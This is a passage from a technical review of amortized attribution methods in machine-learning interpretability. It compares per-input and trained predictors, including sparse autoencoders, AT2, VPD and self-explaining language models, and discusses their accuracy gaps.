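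So far the example has no approximation gap. Now suppose the first and third components interact: the margin is 0.5 higher when both are present or both absent, and 0.5 lower when only one is present. The best additive scores are still (2, 1, 0), but they leave an error of 0.25, which is the approximation gap. The predictor's total error is 0.375, and two thirds of it would remain even if the predictor output the best additive scores exactly.

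The correlation between predicted and actual margins, which Shah and colleagues use to evaluate COAR, is only slightly lower for the predicted scores (0.87) than for the reference scores (0.91), although the predictor gives a component that does nothing a third of the score it gives the most important one. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, if COAR's scores were the best possible, losing a tenth of the explained variance would lower the correlation from 0.65 to about 0.62. An auditor who saw only the 0.62 would probably attribute nearly all of the error to the additive form, and would be right about the amount but could still be misled about individual components.

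### Where the gap comes from

An amortization gap can have four causes, and they call for different remedies.

*Limited capacity* means that no setting of the predictor's parameters gives the right scores for every input, however much data it trains on. In an extreme case, Cremer and colleagues fixed a generator trained on MNIST and gave it a new encoder with no hidden layers, and the amortization gap was 43 nats. In their ordinary two-layer encoders, widening the layers from 200 to 500 units lowered the gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST.

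The same experiment shows how easily the two gaps are confused. When Cremer and colleagues gave the encoder without hidden layers a more flexible form of answer, the inference gap fell from 45 nats to about 13. Nearly all of that improvement was in the amortization gap, since the approximation gap had been only 1.9 nats to begin with. The amortization gap shrank because the parameters that make the answer more flexible also act as extra encoder layers. Adding interaction terms to component scores could have a similar effect, and a researcher who looked only at the total error could wrongly conclude that the interactions mattered.

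*Too few training inputs* produce a predictor that is accurate on the inputs it trained on and worse on new ones. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between its average amortization gap on new inputs and on training inputs. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, isolated it by training an autoencoder on MNIST for 1,000 passes through the data, during which its results on test pictures got steadily worse. They then froze the generator and retrained only the encoder on the test pictures. With the new encoder, the test results hardly deteriorated over the 1,000 passes, so most of the overfitting had been in the original encoder.

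Zhang, Hayes and Barber use "amortization gap" only for the loss already present on the training inputs and treat the generalisation gap as fundamentally different. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) instead counts an overfitted encoder's poor results on test data as a larger amortization gap. The definition above follows the second usage, since it applies to any single input, whether or not it was seen in training. Cremer and colleagues' main figures come from training images, so they leave out the generalisation gap, and the loss on new images was probably larger.

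The obvious remedy is to train on more inputs, which can be generated. Zhang, Hayes and Barber trained the encoder on an equal mix of real pictures and pictures from the model's own generator. On black-and-white MNIST, this reduced the storage needed per pixel, their measure of test performance, from 0.200 to 0.187 bits. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 4.592 to 4.572 bits, a much smaller proportional gain. An attribution predictor could also train on generated pictures, because the network under study can label any picture with the usual number of forward passes. However, generated pictures may not resemble the ones an auditor cares about.

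*Poor optimisation* leaves the predictor with a worse fit than its architecture and data allow. Like limited capacity, it causes errors on both training inputs and new ones, so telling the two apart requires an experiment. If longer training or a different starting point reduces the error but a larger predictor doesn't, poor optimisation was the cause.

*Biased labels* make the predictor learn the wrong scores, as happened with SGD-Shapley. Noise in unbiased labels is not a fifth cause, because its effects shrink with more data and training.

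### Measuring against a converged reference

All of this assumes that w\* is known. In practice a per-input method only estimates it, and a poor estimate can make the amortization gap seem to vanish. Suppose that in the three-component example a short run of ablations gives (2.6, 0.5, 0.3). These scores are off by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, which adds 0.175 to the error. The predictor's gap is only 0.125, so subtracting the error of the ablation scores from the predictor's error gives an apparent gap of −0.05. A researcher might conclude that amortization loses no accuracy, but the predictor still loses a tenth of the explained variance. Apart from sampling error in the test, a negative gap means that the reference has not converged.

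Comparing the two lists of scores directly overstates the gap instead. The average squared difference between the predictions made from the two lists is 0.375, three times the true gap. If the estimates are unbiased, this kind of comparison on average adds the estimates' noise to the predictor's error. So the same noisy reference can make a predictor look better or worse than it is, depending on the comparison.

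Covert and colleagues avoided both problems by judging their predictor against KernelSHAP scores computed from a million samples per image. Cremer and colleagues took similar care with q\*. COAR's published scores are a weaker reference, at least for the larger models, where each score is based on only two to four ablations. A predictor that pooled information across images might well predict the effects of new ablations better than those scores do and still have a substantial gap. Fitting COAR twice on separate halves of the runs would give some idea of how much noise remains, since two converged sets of scores should agree.

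### Sparse autoencoders: a gap that no training can close

The only theorem so far showing that an amortized interpretability method must have a gap concerns sparse autoencoders, a common tool for interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large *dictionary*, where each direction ideally represents one concept, or feature. Its encoder outputs, in one pass, a code that lists which features are active and how strongly. The per-input alternative, *sparse coding*, searches for the best sparse code by solving an optimisation problem for each activation. A code is not an attribution in the sense used here, because it describes what an activation contains rather than how much each component affects the output. But the encoder is related to sparse coding in the same way that an attribution predictor is related to COAR.

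O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder made of one linear layer followed by a simple nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code that a per-input search can. The proof assumes N features, of which at most K are active at once, with K at least 2. A linear map compresses them into M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but at least K log(N/K), and the map keeps different sparse codes well apart. Under these conditions, compressed sensing theory guarantees that the search can recover every code, up to signs.

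The proof starts with inputs in which exactly one feature is active. For these, the linear layer must output the correct strength for the active feature and zero or less for every other, because the nonlinearity that follows sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose features 1 and 2 are now active together. Because the layer is linear, its output for feature 1 is the sum of its outputs for the two separate inputs, which is the correct strength plus whatever feature 2 alone contributed. For the sum to be correct, that contribution must be exactly zero. The same holds for every pair, so the layer must keep all N features perfectly separate. This is impossible when N is larger than M, because the layer's input has only M dimensions and a linear function of M numbers cannot produce more than M independent outputs.

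This gap comes purely from the encoder's limited capacity, so more data or better training can't remove it. But the theorem only concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code, and O'Neill and colleagues point out that it doesn't contradict earlier proofs that similar encoders succeed with high probability on random codes. It doesn't quantify the gap. It also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers, so it sets no limit on a deep attribution predictor.

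Their experiments give some idea of the size of the gap. They used 16 features, 3 of them active, squeezed into 8 dimensions, and measured the average correlation between recovered and true features. When the encoders trained directly on the true codes, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. When every method had the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer beat the one-layer encoder by nearly 10%, and per-input optimisation starting from the one-layer encoder's codes did best. With dictionary and codes both unknown, sparse coding beat all the encoders by more than 10%. The deeper encoder's advantage over the one-layer encoder was slightly larger with 1,000 features.

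On activations from GPT-2, the order changed. Sparse coding had a reconstruction error of 0.070, against 0.061 for the one-layer encoder and 0.055 for the deeper one. The resulting negative amortization gap is probably due to an unconverged reference, since O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised their sparse coding for this scale. The comparison is also uneven because sparse coding used about 19 active features per activation, while the encoders used 31 and 36, and each method had learned its own dictionary. Reconstruction error is a doubtful measure in any case, since *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that even exact reconstruction with a correct dictionary doesn't guarantee the right codes.

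### How much of that gap is really amortization?

The difference in dictionaries matters a great deal. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known features and tested them partly on combinations of features that never occurred together in training. With the true dictionary, per-input search recovered the features almost perfectly. The autoencoders mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.5 on the same correlation measure, and a thousand times more training data didn't help. One variant's score fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the data grew, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute to training that settled on a poor solution.

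They then kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with per-input search. The scores stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, though they should have risen sharply if amortization were the problem. Varying the sparsity penalty over three orders of magnitude made little difference. A dictionary learned by a classical method, which alternates between per-input search and dictionary updates, scored 0.75 to 0.95, although this method also failed with thousands of features. The autoencoders had learned the wrong directions, so searching over combinations of them could not find the right features.

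By the definitions used here, most of what looked like an amortization gap is part of the approximation gap, because it remains even with the best answer of the available form. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call the whole difference between autoencoders and sparse coding an amortization gap in some places and attribute it to the dictionary in others. Their results are also mixed. One autoencoder variant, which keeps a fixed number of features active, learned a good dictionary when there were few features. In a wider set of measurements, replacing the encoder consistently improved results, most of all on the new combinations, so the encoder accounts for part of the loss.

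Other measurements with a fixed dictionary also point to a small gap. For one design with a sparse dictionary, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the encoder and a per-input search had about 82% of their chosen features in common. The search lowered the relative error by 0.024, which the paper attributes to recalculating the features' strengths. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, per-input search at test time only very slightly reduced the part of the reconstruction error that it targeted.

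*The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* argues the opposite. It attributes several known faults, such as features that split into fragments or never activate, to amortized encoders, and reports that these faults became much milder with partly amortized and non-amortized methods. The two positions may be compatible. An autoencoder learns its dictionary and its encoder together, so a weak encoder can distort the dictionary during training, and replacing the encoder afterwards does not undo the distortion. Barin-Pacela and colleagues similarly identify the amortization of dictionary learning as the bottleneck.

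An attribution predictor should avoid this problem. The network, the components and the ablation method are all fixed before its training starts, so a weak predictor can't change the scores it is supposed to predict. The experiment that Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran is still the right one to copy. It replaces the single pass with a converged per-input computation, keeps everything else the same, and measures how much the error falls.

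### When a weaker predictor does better

In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) argue for restricting the predictor (here, the encoder) rather than enlarging it in variational autoencoders trained on small datasets. Enlarging the encoder on MNIST raised the inference gap on test pictures from 8.5 to 11.3 nats. Adding random noise to the encoder's input for half of the training objective, which forces it to give similar answers for similar pictures, reduced the test gap to 6.3 nats. The same method reduced the gap from 28.9 to 23.4 nats on Caltech 101 Silhouettes, a set of object outlines, but not on OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, where the gap was 12.0 nats before and 12.6 after.

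This is consistent with Cremer and colleagues' finding that wider encoders had smaller gaps, because they measured those gaps on training images. On validation images, they also found that a larger encoder overfitted and had a clearly worse ELBO than a model with a more flexible approximate posterior. A larger encoder can shrink the gap on training inputs and widen it on new ones, so a figure for the amortization gap is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured on.

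Part of the benefit that Shu and colleagues report won't carry over to attribution. Their generator trained along with the restricted encoder and also improved, which may account for some of the smaller gap. Zhang, Hayes and Barber tested the noise method with the generator fixed. On black-and-white MNIST, the right amount of noise lowered storage from 0.200 to 0.191 bits per pixel, so the encoder itself handled new pictures better. On CIFAR-10, the best setting saved only 0.001 bits, and more noise made the results worse.

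This smoothness can make predictions less accurate. Shu and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the best encoder trained entirely with noisy inputs returns an average of the correct answers for the training inputs, weighted towards the nearest ones. A predictor of component scores that behaved this way would give an unusual picture roughly the scores of the ordinary pictures closest to it. That is a sensible guess if the network processes them all alike, but not if a small detail of the picture, such as a trigger, switches on different components.

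## Two trained predictors and how they do on new inputs

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe the closest existing system to a full attribution predictor in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights of a small language model into 38,912 pieces and trained a function that scores every piece at every position in any new text. However, the method learns the pieces instead of using heads or neurons, and the scores measure only whether the output depends on a piece, not whether the piece pushes an answer up or down.

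Two other predictors have more informative tests on new inputs, but each covers only part of component attribution. AT2, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, predicts the effect of removing parts of the prompt. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict the effect of a single patch.

### A score for every part at once

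Bushnaq and colleagues' method, VPD, writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ the sum of u_c v_cᵀ over all pieces c

Piece c measures how far the incoming activations point along the direction v_c and writes that amount along the direction u_c. The trained function gives each piece a *causal importance* g_c between 0 and 1. Removing all or part of a piece with importance 0 should leave the model's output unchanged, while a piece with importance 1 has to stay intact. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced such a function for toy models because measuring the importances directly would be intractable.

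Training needs no labels. At each step, the procedure multiplies every piece by a random number between g_c and 1, runs the model with the altered weights, and measures how far its output moves from the original. A penalty on large values of g_c stops the function from rating every piece as important. VPD adds a second set of multipliers and uses gradient ascent to choose values that move the output as far from the original as the importances allow.

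Removing many components together also helps detect backup components. If either of two components can compensate for the loss of the other, they can't both have an importance of 0, because removing both would change the output. Methods that ablate one component at a time in the intact model can assign 0 to both.

The model in the 2026 experiments has four layers and 67 million parameters. Only about 10,000 of the pieces ever matter, and on average 205 of them have an importance above 0 at each position. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only those pieces, the loss on held-out text rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The loss was 2.84 with random multipliers.

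Multipliers chosen by gradient ascent did far more damage. The altered outputs diverged from the originals by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 25 after 160 steps, which Bushnaq and colleagues describe as "clearly not at all robust". They add that complete robustness might not be desirable. Still, the importances are meant to hold for every combination of removals, and they held reasonably well only for typical ones.

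The function may have selected the wrong pieces for a text, or the pieces may divide the network poorly, so these errors alone don't establish an amortization gap. The pieces and the function also train together, so a weak function could distort the pieces, much as a weak encoder can distort a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

Akhauri, AbouElhamayed and colleagues (2024) built *ShadowLLM* to speed up language models by skipping the ordinary heads and neurons that a given prompt doesn't need. They computed an importance score for each head on 2,720 training examples by multiplying its activation A by the gradient of the loss and adding up the absolute values, |A × ∂L/∂A|. They gave neurons a similar score based on their weights. They then trained a small network to rank all the heads and neurons from the output of the first attention layer alone.

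This is an attribution predictor in form, but its labels are close to attribution patching's estimate of the effect of setting a component to zero, so they share that estimate's errors. Taking absolute values also discards the sign. The main tests measured task performance rather than faithfulness. With half of the model skipped, a 13-billion-parameter model averaged 61.2% accuracy on seven tasks, compared with 58.3% for the full model. This is a good result for speed, but the higher accuracy shows that the reduced model doesn't reproduce the full model's behaviour.

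Akhauri and colleagues also found that other kinds of importance score were harder to predict because of outliers and high variance. *Prompt-based Depth Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a router that chooses one of several ready-made sets of blocks to omit for each prompt. The router is easier to train because it doesn't have to predict individual scores.

### AT2 and the effect of removing words

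AT2 scores *sources*, which are parts of the text that a language model has read, such as words or sentences. Its raw material is attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each head draws on each earlier token (a word or part of a word). Researchers often average these weights over all heads to explain an output, which works for some models and fails badly for others. AT2 instead learns how much to trust each head:

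score of source i = the sum of θ_h × a_h,i over all heads h

Here a_h,i is the attention that head h gives to source i while the model writes its response, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the response's tokens. The coefficients θ_h are the same for every input. To predict what happens when some sources are missing, AT2 sums the scores of the remaining sources.

In one example, a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, is asked for a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One head attends strongly to the three distances the kicker scored from, while two others attend mostly to unrelated words. Averaging weights all three heads equally, but AT2 can give the first a large coefficient and the others coefficients near zero.

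The training procedure removes each token with probability one half, by blocking all attention to it, and records how likely the model still is to write a given sentence of its original response. It does this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, which takes 64,000 forward passes. It then adjusts the coefficients to maximise the correlation between predicted and actual effects within each example. Thirty-two ablations are too few to estimate every token's score in a context of several hundred tokens, but the procedure only has to estimate about a thousand coefficients from all the examples together.

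Because correlation ignores scale, the scores show which sources matter more but not how much the probability would fall. Ignoring scale also prevents examples with large effects from dominating training, the way a few images did with Banzhaf values.

The natural baseline for AT2 is a regression fitted separately to each example, which attributes outputs to words the way COAR attributes them to components. In tests on four datasets of summaries and questions, and on two more that traced answers back to a model's written reasoning, AT2 was about as accurate as this regression when the regression used many ablations, requiring at least 32 forward passes per example. AT2 also consistently beat a gradient method and averaged attention, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly.

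AT2 also did well on new kinds of text. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well on news summaries and search questions as coefficients learned from those tasks. For written reasoning, coefficients learned from exam problems also worked on questions about passages and about political opinions. The coefficients also worked when the sources were whole sentences, although training used individual tokens.

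This transfer is probably easier for AT2 than it would be for a network that predicts every score from the prompt, because most of AT2's information about a new input comes from the model's own attention on that input. Only the coefficients come from training. But a head that had little influence in the training examples gets a small coefficient, so AT2 will underrate any information that head contributes on an unusual prompt. The tests average over ordinary tasks and don't measure how often this happens.

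By the break-even formula, AT2 saves enough computation to offset its training after about 2,000 examples if it replaces a regression with 32 ablations, or 250 if it replaces one with 256. Each new example takes less than half the computation of a forward pass, even when AT2 has to recompute the attention weights. AT2 saves less when compared with gradients, because a backward pass takes only about eight times as long as AT2. Based on the reported running times, it would need roughly 18,000 attributions to save time overall. Unlike most of the predictors considered so far, AT2 is also more accurate than the gradient method it competes with.

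*Learning to Attribute with Attention* acknowledges two limits of attention as an input. Attention reflects the direct effect of each source but not interactions between sources. It also relates to everything the model might write next, not just to the word it chose. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to the evidence for both, and AT2 can't easily separate the two sets of evidence.

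There is one coefficient for each head, and a large θ_h means only that the head's attention is a good guide to which words matter. The coefficients are not component scores, because they don't measure the effect of ablating a head and are the same for every input.

### The same design for images and reasoning steps

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to models that reason about pictures. Its predictor estimates how much each region of a picture contributed to a step of the written reasoning. Like AT2, it has one coefficient per head and learns from 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which took about 4.5 hours on one GPU.

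The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects when random sets of regions are hidden, averaged over five kinds of task.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP (sends relevance backward through the network) | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.41 |
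| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The trained predictor matches the best slow method and is about a hundred times faster. Even the random baseline has a correlation above zero. Random scores are all positive, so their sum rises with the number of visible regions, and the model's confidence presumably does too. Part of every correlation in the table may therefore come from the number of visible regions.

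Larger predictors with hidden layers were no more accurate than the linear one. This suggests that capacity isn't the main limit, and that a better predictor would need information that attention doesn't contain. Kang and colleagues also took their training features only from cases where the model answered correctly, so cases where the model was wrong are new to the predictor, which matters for an audit.

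Attention features can work with very little training data when new inputs closely resemble the training inputs. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026), a small network was trained on 200 school mathematics problems to predict how likely an answer would remain if a given token were deleted from the reasoning. On 1,000 further problems from the same collection, its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the measured values.

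### Predicting the result of a patch

Li and colleagues come closer to component attribution because their explainers predict what happens after a change inside the network. They use pairs of factual prompts, such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", each followed by a list of possible answers. In the model under study (the *target model*), they patch an activation from the Paris run into the Rome run at one token. The answer then either stays "Italy" or changes, for instance to "France".

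A second language model, the *explainer*, learns to predict this result. It receives the original prompt, the token's position, the layers involved and the copied activation, which takes the place of a word in its input. It then writes a sentence that predicts whether the output would change and names the answer. Li and colleagues train it on sentences built from the results of real patches.

Patching a single layer rarely changed the answer, so they divided the target's layers into four blocks and patched one block at a time. They averaged the Paris activations across the block's layers and put the resulting vector into every layer of the block. Each patch therefore covers a quarter of the network's depth at one token, which is much coarser than a head or a neuron. The averaging also means that the patch puts the network into a state it would probably never reach on its own.

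Even with blocks, most patches left the answer unchanged, while patches at a few combinations of token and layer always changed it. An explainer could have scored well by learning those combinations. Li and colleagues therefore chose examples so that the patch changed the answer in about half of them, and they limited how often any one combination appeared.

They report exact match, the percentage of cases in which the explainer gets both the kind of result and the answer right:

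| Explainer | Target Qwen3-8B | Target Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The target model itself, trained | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| The target model itself, trained without the activation | 59.9 | 45.2 |
| The other model, trained | 54.1 | 41.7 |
| The target model itself, untrained | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Training is clearly necessary, and each model is best at explaining itself. But the best explainer is still wrong in more than a third of cases, even though the test prompts come from the same collection of facts as the training prompts and have the same format. These figures therefore measure accuracy only on new examples of a familiar task.

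The balancing also left strong patterns in the data. When Llama-3.1-8B was the target, patching the last token of the subject (such as "Rome") in the first eight layers changed the answer in 449 of 478 test cases. Patching the words of the relation ("is the capital of") in the last eight layers changed it in 22 of 370. Li and colleagues publish these counts for every kind of token and block, so one can calculate how well a lookup table would do if it ignored the activation and always gave the result that was more common in training for that kind of token and block.

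This lookup table would score a macro F1 of about 74 at predicting whether the answer changes. Macro F1 combines precision and recall and weights changed and unchanged cases equally. The estimate assumes that the published counts cover the whole test set, and that the table can identify the correct answer among the options but not which wrong option belongs to the other prompt. The trained Llama explainer scored 77.5 with the activation and 73.9 without it. If the assumptions hold, most of the explainer's success here could come from the patch's location. Exact match is a harder test because the explainer must also name the answer.

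Balanced examples also make the explainer look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use. If it were right 80% of the time on both changed and unchanged cases, but only 5% of the patches an auditor tried changed the answer, only about one in six of its predicted changes would be real.

This predictor doesn't save computation either. Each prediction covers one patch and requires running an 8-billion-parameter explainer, which reads a longer prompt and writes a sentence. Running the patch itself takes one forward pass of a model of the same size and gives the true result. The explainer also needs the copied activation, so the Paris run is necessary either way. The experiment shows that a language model can learn something about the effects of patches, but using it for this task would never recover the computation spent on training, however many inputs it was run on.

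### Does reading its own activations give a model an advantage?

Li and colleagues interpret the results as support for the *privileged access hypothesis* that models trained to explain their own internal computations do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. If this is right, an attribution predictor should start as a copy of the network it explains, though it is less clear why a copy does better.

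Reading the activation explains at most part of the self-explainer's advantage in the patching task. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the self-explainer scored 9.9 points higher than the Llama explainer. When trained without the activation, it scored 4.1 points lower but was still 5.8 points ahead of the Llama explainer, which did receive the activation. With Llama as the target, the self-explainer kept about half of its 6.9-point lead when trained without the activation.

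Even the part of the difference that disappears may not come from a model's special ability to read its own activations. To show that it does, Li and colleagues would also have to train the other model without the activation, a comparison their results don't include. If that model also lost about four points, the activation would be equally useful to both models and would explain none of the difference.

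A simpler explanation is that a copy of the target tends to give the same answers as the target. The explainer's sentence has to name either the original answer or the new one, so this similarity helps even without an activation. Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and trained explainers to predict what the target would answer without the hint. A copy of the target can often predict this by simply answering the question. The explainers read only text, yet the self-explainer's lead was larger than in the patching task. With Qwen3-8B as the target, exact match was 83.4% for Qwen and 58.1% for Llama.

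Activations matter more when they are the only evidence. In a separate task, the explainers described in words what a direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activations represents. They trained on features from sparse autoencoders and were tested on held-out features, full activations from ordinary text, and differences between the activations for paired prompts. The training data did not include the last two kinds of vector. Each score is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between a direction's real activity and the activity that another model predicts from the description.

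| Explainer | Held-out features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained map at the start | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the nearest training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
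| Llama-3.1-8B, no training, best of five attempts | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

On held-out features, Qwen is only a few points behind the target. Qwen's score falls by nearly half on full activations, where reusing the description of the nearest training feature would do much better. The target's score falls only on activation differences. A test on held-out features alone would therefore have made Qwen look like a reasonable substitute, although it had failed to learn to read the target's activations in general.

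The table also suggests that an explainer benefits from representing information in a similar way to the target, rather than from self-knowledge. Llama-3-8B is a different model from the target but has almost identical activations, and it explains the target equally well. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B does badly when it has to learn the task and a map from the target's activations to its own at the same time. When Li and colleagues trained the map beforehand to align the two sets of activations, its score on full activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8.

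*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that in such studies generally, a model's better explanations of itself follow from the architecture and aren't evidence of introspection. A model processes its own activations in its own representational space, while any other model needs an additional alignment. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) leaves the question open for models without extra training, and proposes training a different explainer to predict the same model's responses.

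The wider evidence is also mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that explainers that start as a copy of the target usually work better than those that start from another model. But it also cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predict other models' temperatures. It advises treating the hypothesis with caution. Either interpretation supports starting a predictor from the target or a close relative, or aligning the representations first.

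### What a predictor should read

The systems differ in what they read, what they output and how far their test inputs depart from the training inputs.

| Predictor | Reads | Outputs | New inputs in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | the activity of each weight piece (in the 2025 version) | importance from 0 to 1 for every learned piece | held-out text |
| Akhauri and colleagues | output of the first attention layer | ranking of all heads and neurons | the same seven tasks in a different prompt format, and Wikipedia text |
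| AT2 | attention weights of all heads | relative effect of removing each source | tasks absent from the general training set |
| Li and colleagues | prompt, patched activation, position and layers | result of one patch, in words | new prompts from the same collection of facts |

None of the four tests signed component scores on new kinds of input. AT2 has the most demanding transfer test, but it scores words rather than components. The other three deal with the network's internals, but their tests use inputs close to the training data or measure something other than each component's effect.

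A predictor that reads only the raw input, as FastSHAP does, has to learn how the network will process that input. A predictor that reads the first layer's output has a similar drawback, because the later layers haven't run yet. Akhauri and colleagues accept this because their predictor has to run before those layers to skip parts of them. They also tried a small transformer that read the whole input, which did about equally well but used much more compute. An auditor can wait for the full run to finish and then use its activations with little extra compute.

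A predictor takes the least compute when it reads only the activity of the component whose effect it predicts. In the 2025 method for toy models, each weight piece had a tiny network that took one number as input, that piece's activity. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey expected that predictors for other models would need more input, perhaps the activity of every piece. Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching's errors come mostly from the network downstream of the component. This also suggests that predictors need more input, since one that read only the component's activity would miss most of what determines those errors.

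Predicting the sign of an effect may require more information than predicting its size. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to forecast how a model's other behaviours will change when researchers strengthen one behaviour by adding a vector to the model's activations. How much a behaviour changes depends largely on that behaviour alone, but whether it becomes stronger or weaker depends on how it interacts with the steered one. The paper studies behaviours rather than components, but the sign of a component's effect can also depend on other components, as with the backup head in GPT-2 whose effect changes sign after the name movers are ablated.

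None of the four predictors takes gradient scores as input. These may be the most useful input for component attribution, because the predictor would then only have to learn the errors in the scores. Zhang, Zheng and Wang's stored corrections are a simple version of this. A predictor that also took the activations as input could adjust the correction to each input. Testing it on the Mary-and-John task, where the stored corrections made the errors larger in one model, would show whether this helps.

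## Using one circuit, or one learned search, for many inputs

The simplest way to amortize attributions is to compute them for a sample of inputs, average them, and use the result for every later input. Researchers who look for circuits do this routinely, although they rarely call it amortization. They pick a task such as the Mary-and-John sentences, score every component or connection on many prompts, average the scores, and use the highest-scoring ones as the same prediction for every input.

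This constant answer requires no computation per input, so a trained predictor is worth having only if it is clearly more accurate. Let w̄ be the average of the reference attributions and V the average of ‖w\*(x) − w̄‖² over inputs. Among constants, w̄ has the lowest L_reg, which equals V. If every run ablates components independently, the average amortization gap of w̄ is q(1 − q) × V, where q is again the probability that a component is present. A predictor that uses the input can remove at most this much error.

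The constant can also be more accurate than per-input scores. If a quick per-input method is unbiased and its estimates have variance N, its expected squared error is N, while the constant's is V. The constant is therefore better whenever the true scores vary less between inputs than the estimates vary around the truth. In the ResNet-50 example with 1,000 runs per picture, N was at least 23 times the total squared size of the scores, so even predicting zero for every score would have given a lower error. A trained predictor could therefore be more accurate than noisy per-input scores without having learned anything about individual inputs, so tests of such predictors should include the constant as a baseline.

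One circuit shared across prompts sometimes appears to work better than circuits built for single prompts. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) built circuits of 1,000 edges for GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task, where an *edge* is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. Circuits based on a single prompt's scores recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on that prompt. One circuit based on scores averaged over prompts recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the whole dataset. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but Wu and Barez attribute the difference partly to noise in the gradients, which averaging reduces.

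### Learning one ordering for a task

Averaging single-component scores still ignores interactions between components. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead learn one ordering of the components for a whole task by testing many components together. Each component i has a score s_i that starts at zero, and each training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a circuit size k at random, from 1 to one less than the number of components.
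2. Turn the scores into weights α_i = σ(s_i + c), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and c is set so that the weights add up to k.
3. Run the model on a prompt, replacing each component's output with a mixture: a share α_i of its own value and a share 1 − α_i of its value on a contrasting prompt.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

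Because k changes at every step, the scores have to work for circuits of all sizes. Earlier methods of this kind needed a separate training run for each size.

The method leads the circuit leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked edges, patches the rest, and measures the logit gap between the right and wrong answers as a fraction of the full model's gap. The score averages this fraction over circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges.

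A circuit that reproduced the model exactly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does, probably because the ordering puts components that work against that answer last. Such circuits are useful for finding what produces an answer, but they aren't faithful in the sense of predicting what the model does. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared the published node-level Matryoshka circuits with circuits from its own method, which also learns one ranking per task, using a metric that penalises deviations from the model in both directions. Summed over twelve combinations of model and task, its circuits scored 9.1 and the Matryoshka circuits 1.0, where a perfect score would be 12.

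The two methods also train on different interventions. Arora and colleagues patch everything outside the circuit, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch the circuit itself and measure the damage. In tests on attention heads, the Matryoshka ranking was about as good as Vaidyanathan and colleagues' ranking at preserving a behaviour (0.58 against 0.59) but worse at removing it (0.55 against 0.65). So even for a single task, the best fixed ranking depends on which of these effects someone wants to predict.

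Arora and colleagues suggest training an attribution predictor, a function that turns a prompt's features or the model's activations into scores for that prompt. How much it could improve on the learned ordering depends on how much the scores really differ between prompts.

### Do different inputs need different circuits?

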